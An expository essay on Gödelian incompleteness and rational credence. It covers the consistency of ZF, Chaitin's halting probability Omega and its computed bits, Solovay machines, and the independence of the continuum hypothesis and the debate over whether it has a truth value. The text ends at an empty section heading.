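In the model where Z halts, the supposed proof of 0 = 1 has a non-standard number of lines, so nobody could write it out or check it. The model still satisfies every axiom of ZF, and ZF's theorems are exactly the sentences that are true in all models of ZF. "Z never halts" is false in this model, so ZF has no proof of it of any length, and searching longer can't help.

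Gödel's completeness theorem is the result that a theory's theorems are exactly the sentences true in all of its models. It doesn't contradict the incompleteness theorems, because "complete" has two meanings. The rules of logic are complete because they are enough to prove every sentence that is true in all of a theory's models, while ZF is incomplete because some sentences are true in some of its models and false in others.

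### Any credence is coherent

A deductively closed reasoner with ZF's axioms is certain of all ZF's theorems. If "Z never halts" is independent of ZF, the reasoner can give it any credence p from 0 to 1. Independence means that ZF has a model A in which Z never halts and a model B in which it does. The reasoner can give a sentence credence 1 if it is true in both models, p if it is true only in A, 1 − p if it is true only in B, and 0 if it is true in neither. Every theorem then gets credence 1. Two sentences that exclude each other are never true in the same model, so the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences. "Z never halts" is true only in A, so its credence is p.

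If p is 50%, the reasoner is certain of each axiom and certain that 0 isn't 1, but thinks there is an even chance that the axioms imply 0 = 1. Something seems wrong with this reasoner, but it breaks none of the rules of probability, and no set of bets would guarantee it a loss.

To justify a precise credence, you need a reason to choose that number over nearby ones. We can estimate the chance that an unknown digit of pi is 7 because about 10% of the known digits are 7s, and we can estimate Antihydra's chance of halting because its rule resembles a random walk. But nobody has counted how many theories are consistent in a large class of theories like ZF, so anyone who gives Z a 97% chance of running forever would find it hard to explain why the chance shouldn't be 96%.

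Some philosophers, including Isaac Levi and James Joyce, have therefore argued that a reasoner can have a set of credences in a claim instead of a single one. Suppose a person's credences in "Z never halts" run from 90% to 99%. They should pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the claim is true, and should sell one for 99 cents or more. At prices in between, they needn't do either. This avoids false precision, but the person also needs reasons for choosing the ends of the interval, and can't learn anything if it is too wide. Suppose a search has an even chance of finding a contradiction if there is one, and it finds nothing. Bayes' theorem raises a credence of 50% in consistency to 67%, and one of 90% to about 95%, so an interval from 50% to 90% moves up. But an interval that contains every number strictly between 0 and 1 stays the same, however many such searches find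 nothing.

The third option is to suspend judgement and form no credence in the claim. This differs from a credence of 50%, since the person wouldn't regard 50 cents, or any other price, as fair for the ticket. Suspending judgement is reasonable for a theory one has never used, but it is harder to defend for someone who uses ZF to find out what programs do. If ZF proves that some program never halts, the proof is a reason to believe it only if ZF is consistent, because an inconsistent theory would prove the same thing about every program.

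### From true axioms to consistency

One reason to give the consistency of ZF a high credence is that it follows from the truth of the axioms. The rules of logic lead only from truths to truths, so if the axioms are true, every theorem is true, and 0 = 1 can't be a theorem. Nobody should therefore be less confident that ZF is consistent than that its axioms are true.

Someone may well be more confident that the axioms are consistent than that they are true, since a false theory can be consistent, like the theory of strokes in which every sum came out one too small. Suppose they give an 80% credence to the axioms being true, and think there is a 95% chance that the axioms are consistent if they aren't true. Then their credence in consistency should be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 99%. Similarly, any contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in ZF, so we should be at least as confident that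 PA is consistent as that ZF is.

The deductively closed reasoner is certain of every axiom, but this argument doesn't force it to be certain that ZF is consistent. ZF has infinitely many axioms, and being certain of each is different from being certain that all of them are true. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that ZF can't express the claim that all its axioms are true, since no formula of its language picks out exactly the true sentences of that language.

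ZF's theorems about its own consistency are an example of this gap. For each number k, ZF proves that its first k axioms are consistent. A contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so together these theorems cover every possible contradiction. But no single proof in ZF covers every k. Coherence requires certainty about each theorem, but not about the general claim that ZF is consistent.

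A reasoner can close the gap by adding the word "true" to its language, along with the usual laws of truth, and allowing the word in ZF's axiom schemes. It can then carry out the argument and become certain that Z never halts. But its theory is now stronger than ZF, and a different machine searches that theory for contradictions.

### A century without a contradiction

Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that PA is consistent. The proof uses ordinals, which extend counting past the whole numbers. The ordinal ω comes right after all the whole numbers, followed by ω + 1, and much later by ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The first ordinal beyond all such towers is ε₀. Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to each proof in PA, and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another one with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would give a sequence of ordinals that decreases forever, and no such sequence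 exists.

PA can carry out every part of this argument except the last claim. If it could prove that claim too, it would prove its own consistency. So Gentzen's proof won't persuade someone who doubts everything beyond PA, but it replaces a general worry about induction with one definite principle about ordinals that many people find evident.

Nobody has an argument of this kind for all of ZF. We can prove ZF consistent by assuming that an "inaccessible cardinal" exists, a size so large that the sets built before that stage satisfy all of ZF's axioms. This assumption is stronger than ZF, so anyone who doubts ZF has even more reason to doubt the assumption.

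The other evidence is that mathematicians have used ZF since the 1920s, when it took roughly its present form, without finding a contradiction. When foundational systems have turned out to be inconsistent, people have usually noticed fairly soon. Bertrand Russell found the contradiction in Gottlob Frege's system in 1901, eight years after Frege published the first volume on it. Rosser helped to refute Alonzo Church's 1932 system three years after it appeared, and a system that Quine published in 1940 after two.

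This is good evidence against a short contradiction but weaker evidence against a long one. The shortest proof of 0 = 1 might have more lines than anyone could ever write, and the record for six-state machines shows how long a small program can run before it halts. Most mathematics uses only a small part of ZF, so the evidence is stronger for the consistency of that part than for the rest.

Some people have looked hard for a contradiction. Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, doubted the principle of induction, and in September 2011 he announced a proof that PA is inconsistent. Within days Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently found an error, and Nelson withdrew the claim. One failed attempt doesn't show much, but it does show that experts would examine a serious claim of this kind at once rather than dismiss it because of its conclusion.

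For a person with this evidence, a credence very close to 1 that PA is consistent seems right, and a slightly lower one for ZF. The deductively closed reasoner learns nothing from the record of unsuccessful searches, because ZF already proves, for each n, that Z hasn't halted after n steps. If it favours consistency, it must do so from the start or because it trusts its axioms.

### Adding consistency as an axiom

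We can add "ZF is consistent" as an axiom and call the new theory ZF₁. ZF₁ proves that Z never halts, but it can't prove its own consistency, so we add that consistency as another axiom to get ZF₂, then ZF₃ and so on. We can also combine all these theories into one, add the consistency of the combined theory, and continue.

Turing studied such sequences in 1939 and found that their theories seem to prove a surprising amount. For every program p that never halts, the theory just after the first combination can prove that p never halts, if we describe the list of theories in the right way.

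1. Write a program that lists ZF, ZF₁, ZF₂ and so on for as long as p keeps running. Let U be the combination of everything it lists, and let S be U with the extra axiom "U is consistent".
2. Write the listing program so that it adds S itself to the list if p ever halts.
3. If p halted, U would therefore include S, and with it the axiom "U is consistent". By the second theorem, U would then be inconsistent.
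4. But S has the axiom that U is consistent. So S proves that p never halts.

If p never halts, S is a harmless extension of ZF that adds only some plausible claims about consistency. If p does halt, S is inconsistent and its proof is worthless. We can't tell which case holds without knowing whether p halts, which was the original question.

Solomon Feferman went further in 1962, starting from PA and adding stronger axioms. The axioms added at each stage state that if the theory so far proves a property of 0, of 1, and so on for every number, then every number has the property. Feferman showed that every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof somewhere in a sequence of theories built this way. Again, the proof depends on choosing the right description of the sequence. No program can pick out enough good descriptions to reach every truth while avoiding all the bad ones, because such a program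 would let us list exactly the truths of arithmetic, which the first theorem rules out.

A reasoner that accepts ZF has good grounds for accepting ZF₁, but they are the same grounds it already had for trusting ZF. If it was 99% confident that ZF is consistent, adding this as an axiom gives it no reason to be more confident.

### Can people see what the system cannot prove?

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows minds aren't machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Suppose someone proposes a machine that can prove everything a human mathematician can. If the machine is consistent, it can't prove its own Gödel sentence. According to Lucas and Penrose, the mathematician can see that the sentence is true, and so can do something the machine can't.

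Hilary Putnam had already given the main objection in 1960. The mathematician can prove that *if* the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician has to know that the machine is consistent. People believe ZF is consistent because no one has found a contradiction in it and its axioms seem plausible, but Frege also found the axioms of his system plausible, and it was inconsistent. People would have much less evidence for the consistency of a machine complicated enough to match a human mathematician.

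Penrose's later version starts from a mathematician who knows that a particular theory F captures everything they can establish, and knows that their own reasoning is sound. They could then conclude that F is consistent, so F would have to prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out. The argument shows that nobody can know both things with mathematical certainty. But it doesn't show that no such F exists, since the mathematician's reasoning might match a theory that they can't identify or can't prove sound.

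In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more carefully that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are questions about the solutions of polynomial equations that the human mind could never settle by any proof. In 2012 Merlin Carl and Boris Moroz constructed an equation that suggests what such a problem might look like. It has a solution exactly if a theory closely related to ZFC is inconsistent. But people can still look beyond ZFC for a reason to believe that it has no solution, whereas no mathematical proof of any kind could settle the questions Gödel described.

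Gödel was inclined to believe that the mind surpasses every machine, but didn't claim to have proved it. He allowed that a finite rule might produce all the axioms that people find evident. People might then recognise each axiom as true, but they could never know with mathematical certainty that everything the rule produced was correct. They would be much like the deductively closed reasoner, certain of each axiom but not of all of them together. They could still be very confident that the rule would never produce a contradiction, but even with unlimited time their credence would have to stay below 1.

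## Chaitin's Omega: a definite number whose digits look like coin flips

ZF can't settle whether the single program Z halts. In 1975 Gregory Chaitin defined a number, Ω, whose binary digits together encode which programs halt. Ω has an exact value, and a simple program can approximate it ever more closely. Yet anyone who predicts its digits one after another will do no better in the long run than someone predicting flips of a fair coin.

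### A program written by coin flips

Suppose a universal machine reads its program one bit at a time, and we flip a coin whenever it needs another bit. Ω is the probability that the machine halts. Each universal machine has its own Ω (Barmpalias, 2017, *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega*), but the main results hold for all of them.

The programs have to be self-delimiting, meaning the machine can detect where a program ends without an end marker. No halting program can therefore be the beginning of another. Coin flips produce any particular n-bit program with probability 2^−n, and Ω is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that halt. Without the restriction, the sum could exceed 1, since the two one-bit strings and the four two-bit strings would already add up to 2 if they were all halting programs.

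Here is a toy machine with only five programs. If the coin flips don't produce any of them, the machine keeps reading bits forever.

| Program | Probability | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | runs forever |
| 01 | 1/4 | halts after 20 steps |
| 100 | 1/8 | halts after 5,000 steps |
| 101 | 1/8 | runs forever |
| 1100 | 1/16 | halts after 3 steps |

The machine halts with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 7/16, which is 0.0111 in binary.

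Now suppose we don't know which programs halt, but someone tells us that the first three bits of Ω are 011. Then Ω is at least 3/8 and less than 1/2.

1. Run all five programs side by side, and add a program's probability to a running total when it halts.
2. The total is 1/16 after 3 steps, 5/16 after 20 steps and 7/16 after 5,000 steps. Stop there, because it has passed 3/8.
3. If 00 or 101 halted later, it would add at least 1/8 and bring the total to at least 9/16. But Ω is less than 1/2, so neither of them ever halts.

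The same method works for a universal machine. The first n bits fix Ω to within 2^−n. Once the running total reaches the number given by those bits, no other program of up to n bits can halt, because it would add at least 2^−n and push the total above Ω. So the first n bits of Ω are enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt. Barmpalias reports a calculation that, for one machine, the first 7,780 bits contain the answer to the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody could find the answer this way, because the time needed to extract the answers from n bits grows faster than any computable function of n.

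### Sixty-four known bits

The running total never falls, and it gets as close to Ω as we like, but we usually can't tell which of its bits are final. If the total is 0.0111 and another four-bit program halts, the new total is 0.1000, and all four bits have changed. Once the first bit is 1, it is final, because the total has reached 1/2 and can't fall, but a 0 there could still change unless we can prove that the remaining programs won't add enough to reach 1/2.

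Calude, Dinneen and Shu (2002), in *Computing a Glimpse of Randomness*, managed to prove this for one machine, and so found the first 64 bits of its Ω:

00000010 00000100 00011000 10000110 10001111 11001011 10111010 00010000

Every program for this machine has a length divisible by 7. Calude and colleagues ran all the candidates of up to 84 bits for up to 100 instructions, and proved that any still running would never halt. About 3.2 million programs halted. The shortest of these produce the first 1s in the bits above. The only halting program of 7 bits puts a 1 in the 7th place, and the only one of 14 bits puts a 1 in the 14th. There are three of 21 bits, and 3 is 11 in binary, so they put 1s in the 20th and 21st places. The fifty 35-bit programs put a 1 in the 34th place, but the 311 programs of 42 bits add another there, which carries into the 33rd.

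Solving the halting problem for programs of up to 84 bits gave only the first 64 bits of Ω with certainty, because the many longer programs could together still change the bits after that. Calude and colleagues proved that these longer programs contribute less than 2^−68 in total, but even that could cause a carry as far back as the 65th bit. The method can't go much further, since it needs a proof that each non-halting program runs forever.

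Only 7 of the first 32 bits are 1s, compared with 16 of the next 32. The early bits are mostly 0s because this machine has few short programs. Randomness is a property of Ω's whole infinite sequence of bits, so any finite beginning is compatible with it.

### Why Ω can't be compressed

A plain list of halting answers contains a lot of redundancy. If we know that exactly 412 of 1,000 programs halt, we can run them all until 412 have stopped, and then we know that the others never will. The number 412 takes only 9 bits to write, yet it gives us 1,000 answers. Ω has almost no redundancy of this kind:

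1. Suppose a program prints the first n bits of Ω.
2. Extend it so that it uses these bits to find every halting program of up to n bits, runs them all, and prints a string that none of them prints. The extra instructions take some fixed number of bits, c, that is essentially the same for every n.
3. The extended program halts, and its output differs from the output of every halting program of up to n bits. So it must be longer than n bits.
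4. The original program must therefore be longer than n − c bits.

For large n, the shortest program that prints the first n bits of Ω is hardly shorter than those bits. By contrast, one short program can print as many digits of pi as we like.

### Betting on the next bit

Another test of randomness, easier to pass than incompressibility, is based on gambling. A bettor starts with a dollar and sees the bits in order. Before each bit, the bettor may stake any part of their money on its value, and gains the stake if right or loses it if wrong. A sequence passes if no computable strategy can make the money grow without bound. *Randomness and Differentiability* (2011) attributes the idea of testing randomness with computable betting strategies to Claus-Peter Schnorr. Every sequence that is incompressible in the same sense as Ω passes the test, but Schnorr proved that some others do too, according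 to *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009).

Many sequences that look random fail this test. A bettor who calculates the binary digits of pi can double the money on every bet. If 60% of the bits in a sequence were 1s, staking a fifth of the money on 1 each time would increase the money by about 2% per bit. Even an uncomputable sequence can fail, such as one that records whether each program in a list halts. The bettor can run the nth program for n steps, stake everything on "halts" if it has stopped, and otherwise stake nothing. This strategy never loses, and with an ordinary listing of programs it wins infinitely often.

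No computable betting strategy can win without bound on the bits of Ω, because we could use it to compress them. The bets are fair, so a bettor who starts with one dollar still has one dollar on average over all possible sequences of coin flips. At most one sequence in 1,024 can therefore ever take the bettor to $1,024. We can list the beginnings of these sequences by following the strategy, and because they are so rare, we can give each one a code about 10 bits shorter than the beginning itself. If the bettor reached $1,024 on Ω, we could save about 10 bits in describing its first bits, and larger winnings would save more. But we can never save more than a fixed number of bits on Ω, so each strategy can win only a limited amount.

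Reading the bits in a different order doesn't help, even if the bettor uses the bits already seen to choose the next one to bet on. The incompressibility of Ω is equivalent to a property called Martin-Löf randomness, and any sequence with this property defeats all such strategies. Until recently, nobody knew whether every sequence that defeats them has the property. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness*, proved with help from GPT-6.2 Astra that some don't. Their counterexamples contain hidden rules, such as three particular bits having an even sum. Someone who has seen all three bits can check the rule, but a bettor can profit from it only by identifying the three positions before reading the last bit. Ω has no hidden rules of this kind, so it is more random than the betting game requires.

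### How many bits can a theory prove?

The betting result gives a quick proof of Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, which states that a sound theory with machine-checkable proofs can determine only finitely many bits of Ω. If such a theory determined infinitely many, a bettor could search its theorems for one that gives the value of some bit, then for one that gives a later bit, and so on. By staking everything on these bits and nothing on the others, the bettor would double the money infinitely often, which contradicts the betting result.

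Chaitin also found that a theory T can determine at most H(T) + C bits of Ω, as Solovay (1999) states the result in *A version of Ω for which ZFC cannot predict a single bit*. H(T) is the length of the shortest program that specifies T's arithmetical theorems, and C depends on the machine. For one machine that Chaitin described, C is 15,328. We can always add the correct values of the next 10,000 bits as an axiom, but T then takes about 10,000 more bits to specify.

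Solovay's own theorem is more surprising. It describes a universal machine U for which ZFC, if sound, can't determine even one bit of Ω.

1. Take an ordinary universal machine V. If a program for U starts with 0, U ignores the 0 and runs the rest on V. This makes U universal.
2. Programs that start with 1 are traps. They search ZFC's theorems for one that gives the value of any bit of U's own Ω. (U can refer to itself because a program can use its own text.) If there is no such theorem, the traps run forever.
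3. Suppose the first such theorem says that the second bit is 1. Ω must then lie between 1/4 and 1/2, or between 3/4 and 1. Each range has its own trap, a two-bit program that halts if the running total enters that range.
4. If the total goes above 1/4, the first trap halts and adds 1/4 to Ω, which pushes it above 1/2. If the total ever went above 3/4, the second trap would push it above 1, which is impossible for a probability.
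5. So Ω is in neither range, and the theorem is false. The same method works for a theorem about any other bit.

If ZFC is sound, it therefore proves no such theorem, and the traps never halt. U's Ω is then exactly half of V's, because each of V's halting programs has become one bit longer, so the first bit of U's Ω must be 0. Anyone who trusts ZFC to prove only truths can know this bit, although ZFC can't prove its value. Solovay points out that this doesn't require full soundness, only that ZFC never proves that a program halts when it doesn't.

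This doesn't conflict with the 64 bits that Calude and colleagues found, because many different machines have the same halting probability, and what ZFC can prove about that number depends on which machine we use to describe it. Calude (2002), in *Chaitin Ω numbers, Solovay machines, and Gödel incompleteness*, proved that every Ω is also the halting probability of some machine for which ZFC can determine only the bits before the first 0. The 64 bits start with a 0, so there is a machine with the same Ω for which ZFC can't determine any of them.

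Chaitin called the theorem about Ω "a much stronger incompleteness result" than Gödel's, but Raatikainen (2000) questioned such claims. The theorem is stronger in one respect, since a theory can settle infinitely many halting questions but only finitely many bits of Ω. Calude's result is a good reason not to measure how much a theory can prove by the number of bits it settles.

### A credence of one half

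We can also use betting strategies to work out which credences to have. Suppose a reasoner has seen the earlier bits and gives credence p to the next one being 1. It can bet a fraction p of its money on 1 and the rest on 0, with the winning part doubled. If p is always 1/2, its money stays the same. If it is 90% confident in each guess, its money is multiplied by 1.8 when it is right and by 0.2 when it is wrong. On Ω, a computable method of guessing is right only half the time in the long run, so the reasoner loses 64% of its money for every right guess paired with a wrong one.

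Therefore, no computable policy can beat a credence of 1/2 for every bit by more than a limited amount. Someone who knows the first 64 bits can multiply their money by 2^64 by betting on them, but they can't keep doing this. For the digit of pi, a credence of 10% was sensible only until the reasoner had time to calculate it. More time doesn't help with Omega in the long run, because the betting theorem covers strategies that spend any computable amount of time on each bit, even a trillion years.

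Barmpalias describes another result that shows extra computation achieves little. Running the approximation for 2^t steps instead of t reduces the remaining error by at most a constant factor, which does not depend on t. The same is true if we replace 2^t by any other computable function of t, although the constant may be different.

### Guesses that eventually become correct

A limit reasoner, which can revise its answers by trial and error, still gets every bit of Ω right eventually. It guesses each bit by reading the same bit of the current running total. Since the total never falls, neither does the number formed by its first k bits, so those bits can change at most 2^k − 1 times, or 1,023 times for the first ten bits. After the last change, they are all correct.

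Omega's bits can be both unpredictable and the eventual result of a simple program because a bettor has to place each bet by some definite time, while the limit reasoner has no deadline. If a program could compute a time by which each bit was sure to have settled, the bettor could wait until then and win every bet.

Suppose a bettor knows the first n bits of Ω. If the next bit is 1, the running total will eventually grow large enough to prove it, and the bettor can then safely stake everything. About half the bits of Ω are 1s, so there are infinitely many chances to win this way. But if the next bit is 0, the proof never comes, and a bettor who insists on having it will wait forever. They therefore need a rule for when to give up. Whatever computable rule they choose, the proof will arrive in time for only finitely many bits, since otherwise their money would grow without bound.

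The advice to have a credence of 1/2 applies to computable reasoners, and coherence doesn't require it. A deductively closed reasoner with the axioms of PA is certain of every true claim that a program halts, and so of every true claim that Ω is greater than some fraction. If it learns the first n bits and the next one is 1, it is immediately certain of that. If the next bit is 0, its axioms can't always prove it. By Chaitin's theorem, a reasoner that isn't told any bits can be certain of only finitely many.

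An oracle reasoner can find any bit of Ω, so it doesn't need to assign probabilities to the bits. To get the first bit, it asks whether the running total ever reaches 1/2, which is an ordinary halting question. It then asks about 3/4 if the answer was yes or 1/4 if it was no, and continues this way, finding n bits with n questions. But machines that use the oracle have their own halting probability, whose bits are as unpredictable to the oracle reasoner as Ω's are to an ordinary program.

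## The continuum hypothesis: is there a fact to be uncertain about?

The continuum hypothesis is a claim about infinite sets, and even an oracle reasoner could not find out whether it is true by asking questions about programs. Many mathematicians and philosophers doubt that it has a definite truth value.

Two sets have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, for example, because we can pair each n with 2n. In 1874 Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers, the points on a continuous line, than whole numbers. In a later, simpler proof, he showed how to take any list of real numbers and construct a new number that differs from the first number in its first decimal digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. The new number isn't on the list, so no list contains all the real numbers.

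A set is countable if a list can contain all its members. Cantor looked for an uncountable set of real numbers smaller than the set of all real numbers, and couldn't find one. The continuum hypothesis, or CH, is the claim that there is none. The size of the set of whole numbers is written ℵ₀, the next larger size is ℵ₁, then ℵ₂ and so on. In this notation, CH is the claim that there are exactly ℵ₁ real numbers. Hilbert put the problem first on his list of problems for the twentieth century.

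### A smaller universe and a larger one

In 1938 Gödel announced a proof that ZFC can't refute CH if ZFC is consistent. The proof describes a restricted universe of sets, called L, in which CH is true.

1. Build L in stages, starting from the empty set. At each stage, add only the sets that a formula can pick out from those already there. Continue through all the ordinals.
2. For each axiom of ZFC, we can prove that the axiom is true in L.
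3. A real number amounts to a set of whole numbers, namely the positions of the 1s in its binary digits. Gödel showed that every set of whole numbers in L appears at a stage with only countably many stages before it.
4. There are ℵ₁ stages of this kind, and each adds only countably many sets. L therefore has only ℵ₁ real numbers, so CH is true there.
5. If ZFC refuted CH, CH would also have to be false in L, and ZFC would contradict itself.

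In 1963 Paul Cohen proved that a consistent ZFC can't prove CH either. Cohen's method, called forcing, adds new sets to a universe.

1. Start with a model M of ZFC that has only countably many sets in total. M still has a set that it treats as uncountable, because the list that would pair this set with the whole numbers isn't in M. We can see such a list only from outside.
2. Plan to add ℵ₂ new infinite strings of 0s and 1s, where ℵ₂ is whatever M takes it to be. Describe them by finite conditions, such as "the 7th bit of the 3rd string is 1".
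3. A condition fixes only finitely many bits, so we can always extend it to make two of the new strings differ, or to make a new string differ from a given string in M. M can express only countably many requirements like these. From outside, we can therefore list them and satisfy them one by one, which gives us the complete strings.
4. Add the strings to M, along with everything that we can construct from them. Each truth about the enlarged model follows from some finite condition that "forces" it, and M can work out which conditions force which sentences. Cohen used this to show that all the axioms of ZFC are still true.
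5. Check that M's ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are still different sizes after the new sets arrive. They are, so the enlarged model has at least ℵ₂ real numbers and CH is false in it.

Set theorists can rearrange the argument so that it assumes only the consistency of ZFC. With other conditions, forcing can make CH true by adding a list that pairs the real numbers with ℵ₁. It can also give the real numbers size ℵ₃, ℵ₁₇ or almost any other uncountable size. Cohen used the same method to show that ZF can't prove the axiom of choice. UA.News' *AI has deciphered 1,000 pages of mathematician Kurt Gödel's notes* reports that in 2026 researchers using Claude found a nearly complete proof of this result, which Gödel had written about twenty years before Cohen.

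### Programs run the same way in both

Forcing adds new sets of whole numbers but no new whole numbers. A program therefore takes the same steps in M and in the enlarged model, and it halts in both or in neither. Every arithmetical sentence also has the same truth value in both models. Halting and arithmetical truth are likewise the same in a universe and its L.

So neither CH nor its denial helps ZFC prove anything new about arithmetic. Suppose ZFC with CH as an extra axiom proves that some program never halts. Then the program never halts in the L of any model of ZFC, because CH is true there, and so it never halts in the model itself. ZFC therefore proves this without CH. A similar argument, with forcing in place of L, works for the denial of CH. Even if an oracle reasoner added every true arithmetical sentence to ZFC, CH would still be independent of the resulting theory, provided ZFC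 is sound about arithmetic.

This makes CH quite different from the claim that Z never halts. A model in which Z halts is faulty because it contains non-standard numbers. If M contains only the ordinary whole numbers, so does Cohen's enlarged model, and neither has a comparable fault. The two models contain different sets of whole numbers, and it is much less clear what would make one of them right.

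According to *Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (2022), some philosophers and set theorists think CH has a truth value that we know, others think it has one we don't know, others think it has none, and others think the question is meaningless.

### Looking for new axioms

Gödel thought that CH was either true or false, and that ZFC doesn't describe the universe of sets fully enough to determine which. Pluralists often compare CH to Euclid's parallel postulate, which is true in some geometries and false in others, but *Hierarchical Multiverse of Sets* (2023) notes that Gödel rejected the comparison. He proposed adding axioms stating that certain very large infinite sizes exist (inaccessible cardinals are among the smallest), and conjectured that these axioms would settle CH.

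These large-cardinal axioms have settled many other questions that ZFC leaves open, especially about sets of real numbers with fairly simple definitions. But in 1967 Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay showed that the standard ones can't settle CH. The forcing that changes whether CH holds uses far fewer conditions than the size of the large cardinal, and a forcing that small leaves the cardinal's special properties intact. So if a large-cardinal axiom is consistent with ZFC, it remains consistent when either CH or its denial is added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* remarks that the test case Gödel chose for the programme is precisely where it fails.

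We can also look for counterexamples to CH among sets that we can define. Cantor's early work with Ivar Bendixson showed that there are none among the closed sets, those that contain all their limit points, and large-cardinal axioms rule them out for a much wider class. This looks like checking Goldbach's conjecture for one even number after another, but it is weaker evidence because the sets in this class are not typical. The proofs show that each uncountable one contains a copy of the Cantor set, which has as many points as the whole line, while the axiom of choice implies that some other uncountable sets of real numbers contain no such copy.

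The set theorist Hugh Woodin has developed arguments on both sides. His earlier argument supports an axiom called (∗). Roughly, the axiom means that any sentence of a certain kind about sets of size up to ℵ₁ is already true if forcing could make it true. This makes the universe of sets as rich as possible in one respect and implies that there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers, so CH is false. In his later argument, Woodin looks for a universe built in an orderly way like L, but large enough to contain all the known large cardinals. One candidate axiom of this type implies CH, though the encyclopedia describes a variant that implies CH is false.

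If Gödel and Woodin are right that there is an answer, an ordinary credence is appropriate, and it should depend on how plausible the competing axioms are. Someone might give 30% to an axiom that implies CH, 50% to one that refutes it, and 20% to neither being true, and think CH has an even chance in the last case. Their credence in CH should then be 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 40%. ZFC's independence results allow any other credence too, as they did for Z, so the choice must depend entirely on the evidence for the axioms.

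Some of that evidence might come from outside mathematics. Hoek (2020), in *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis*, argues that CH is false because of how random processes behave. Imagine a spinner that can stop at any angle, and suppose that each exact angle has chance 0, that every set of angles has some chance of containing the result, and that the chances of countably many exclusive events add up. Stanisław Ulam proved in 1930 that this is impossible if CH is true:

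1. If CH is true, we can put the angles in an order in which each has only countably many before it. For every angle x, number the earlier ones 0, 1, 2 and so on.
2. Let E(y, n) be the event that the spinner stops at an angle x for which y is earlier and has number n.
3. Take any angle y. The chance of stopping at y or at an angle before it is 0, since there are only countably many of these. So y almost certainly comes before the result and has some number. For at least one n, then, E(y, n) has a positive chance.
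4. There are uncountably many angles but only countably many numbers, so a single n must work for uncountably many angles y.
5. For that n, these events exclude each other, because only one angle earlier than x has number n. But at most two exclusive events can have a chance of ½ or more, at most three a chance of ⅓ or more, and so on, so uncountably many can't all have positive chances.

The assumption that every set of angles has a chance is doubtful. Standard probability theory gives chances only to "measurable" sets, and Hoek argues that this restriction is a mathematical convenience that matches nothing in nature. But the axiom of choice lets us divide the circle into countably many sets that are rotated copies of one another. If they all had the same chance, the total would be either 0 or infinite, when it should be 1. So even for a perfectly symmetrical spinner, Hoek has to accept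 that rotating an event can change its chance. It seems easier to believe that chance is undefined for some sets.

### Many universes

In *The set-theoretic multiverse* (2011), Hamkins argues that the search for the right axiom to settle CH is a mistake. There are, on this view, many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and CH is true in some universes and false in others. The answer is then what set theorists already know about where CH is true, where it is false, and how to move from one kind of universe to the other.

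*Is the dream solution to the continuum hypothesis attainable?* (2012) adds an argument that no future axiom will be a "dream solution", meaning one that everybody finds obviously true and that settles CH. Set theorists have long experience of universes where CH holds and universes where it fails, and each universe has another very close to it in which CH has the opposite truth value. They would see any axiom that settled CH as ruling out universes they know to be perfectly good, so they wouldn't find it obviously true.

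A follower of Gödel can reply that the experience is only of countable models. Cohen's construction starts from such a model, which leaves out most sets, so we can add some. If a universe of all sets exists, nothing can be added to it. Hamkins thinks there is no such universe, so the argument about future axioms persuades mainly people who already have some sympathy for the multiverse.

Another problem is how many universes to admit. If every model of ZFC counts equally, then so do models in which Z halts, and whether Z halts becomes indeterminate too. Yet we believe such models exist because we believe ZFC is consistent, and if it is, Z never halts. *The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021) raises the related worry that if ZFC is inconsistent, it has no models, and the multiverse is a "nulliverse".

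One response is to start from a single universe and admit only those that forcing can reach from it, by adding sets or undoing such additions. A sentence is then true if it is true in all of these universes, so every arithmetical sentence keeps a definite truth value but CH does not. Woodin has objected that, if a conjecture about forcing is correct, this view makes a large class of truths about the entire universe computable from the truths about a small part of it, which seems to underestimate how rich the universe is. *Higher-Order Platonism and Multiversism* (2023) points out that Hamkins can't define truth this way, because no collection of models exhausts his multiverse.

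A pluralist can be certain that CH is true in L and false in Cohen's enlarged model. But a credence in CH on its own would have to be a credence about which universe is the real one, and a pluralist thinks no single universe is. The credence also couldn't be the proportion of universes in which CH is true, because nobody has a natural way to count them.

### Feferman's doubt

Feferman, whose sequences of theories reached every arithmetical truth, had no doubts about the whole numbers. But in *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?*, Feferman (1997) described the belief that CH is inherently vague as a "gut feeling", though one based on history and philosophy. Historically, many attempts to settle CH had failed, and Lévy and Solovay's result blocks a great many proposed solutions. Philosophically, he doubted the idea of an arbitrary set of whole numbers, one that need not follow any rule.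 We have a clear idea of what it means to keep counting, but CH is about all such sets, and pairings between them, at once.

Feferman made this more precise with a set theory in which "A or not A" is an axiom only for some sentences A, those about domains we understand clearly. A sentence A counts as definite if the theory can prove "A or not A". Feferman conjectured that CH isn't definite in this sense, and Rathjen proved it in *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories* (2016). The theorem shows that a person can accept a good deal of set theory without being committed to CH having an answer. But it gives no reason to adopt the weaker logic, and anyone who keeps ordinary logic can prove "CH or not CH" in one line.

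In *Thoughts on CH 1*, martdowd (2014) responded to Feferman's view by arguing that most mathematicians regard ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and the set of all sets of whole numbers as definite objects. ZFC proves that this last set either can be paired one-to-one with ℵ₁ or contains at least ℵ₂ members, so on this argument the continuum hypothesis is either true or false. But the argument assumes that "all sets of whole numbers" picks out a single collection, which is what Feferman questioned.

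### What would settle a bet?

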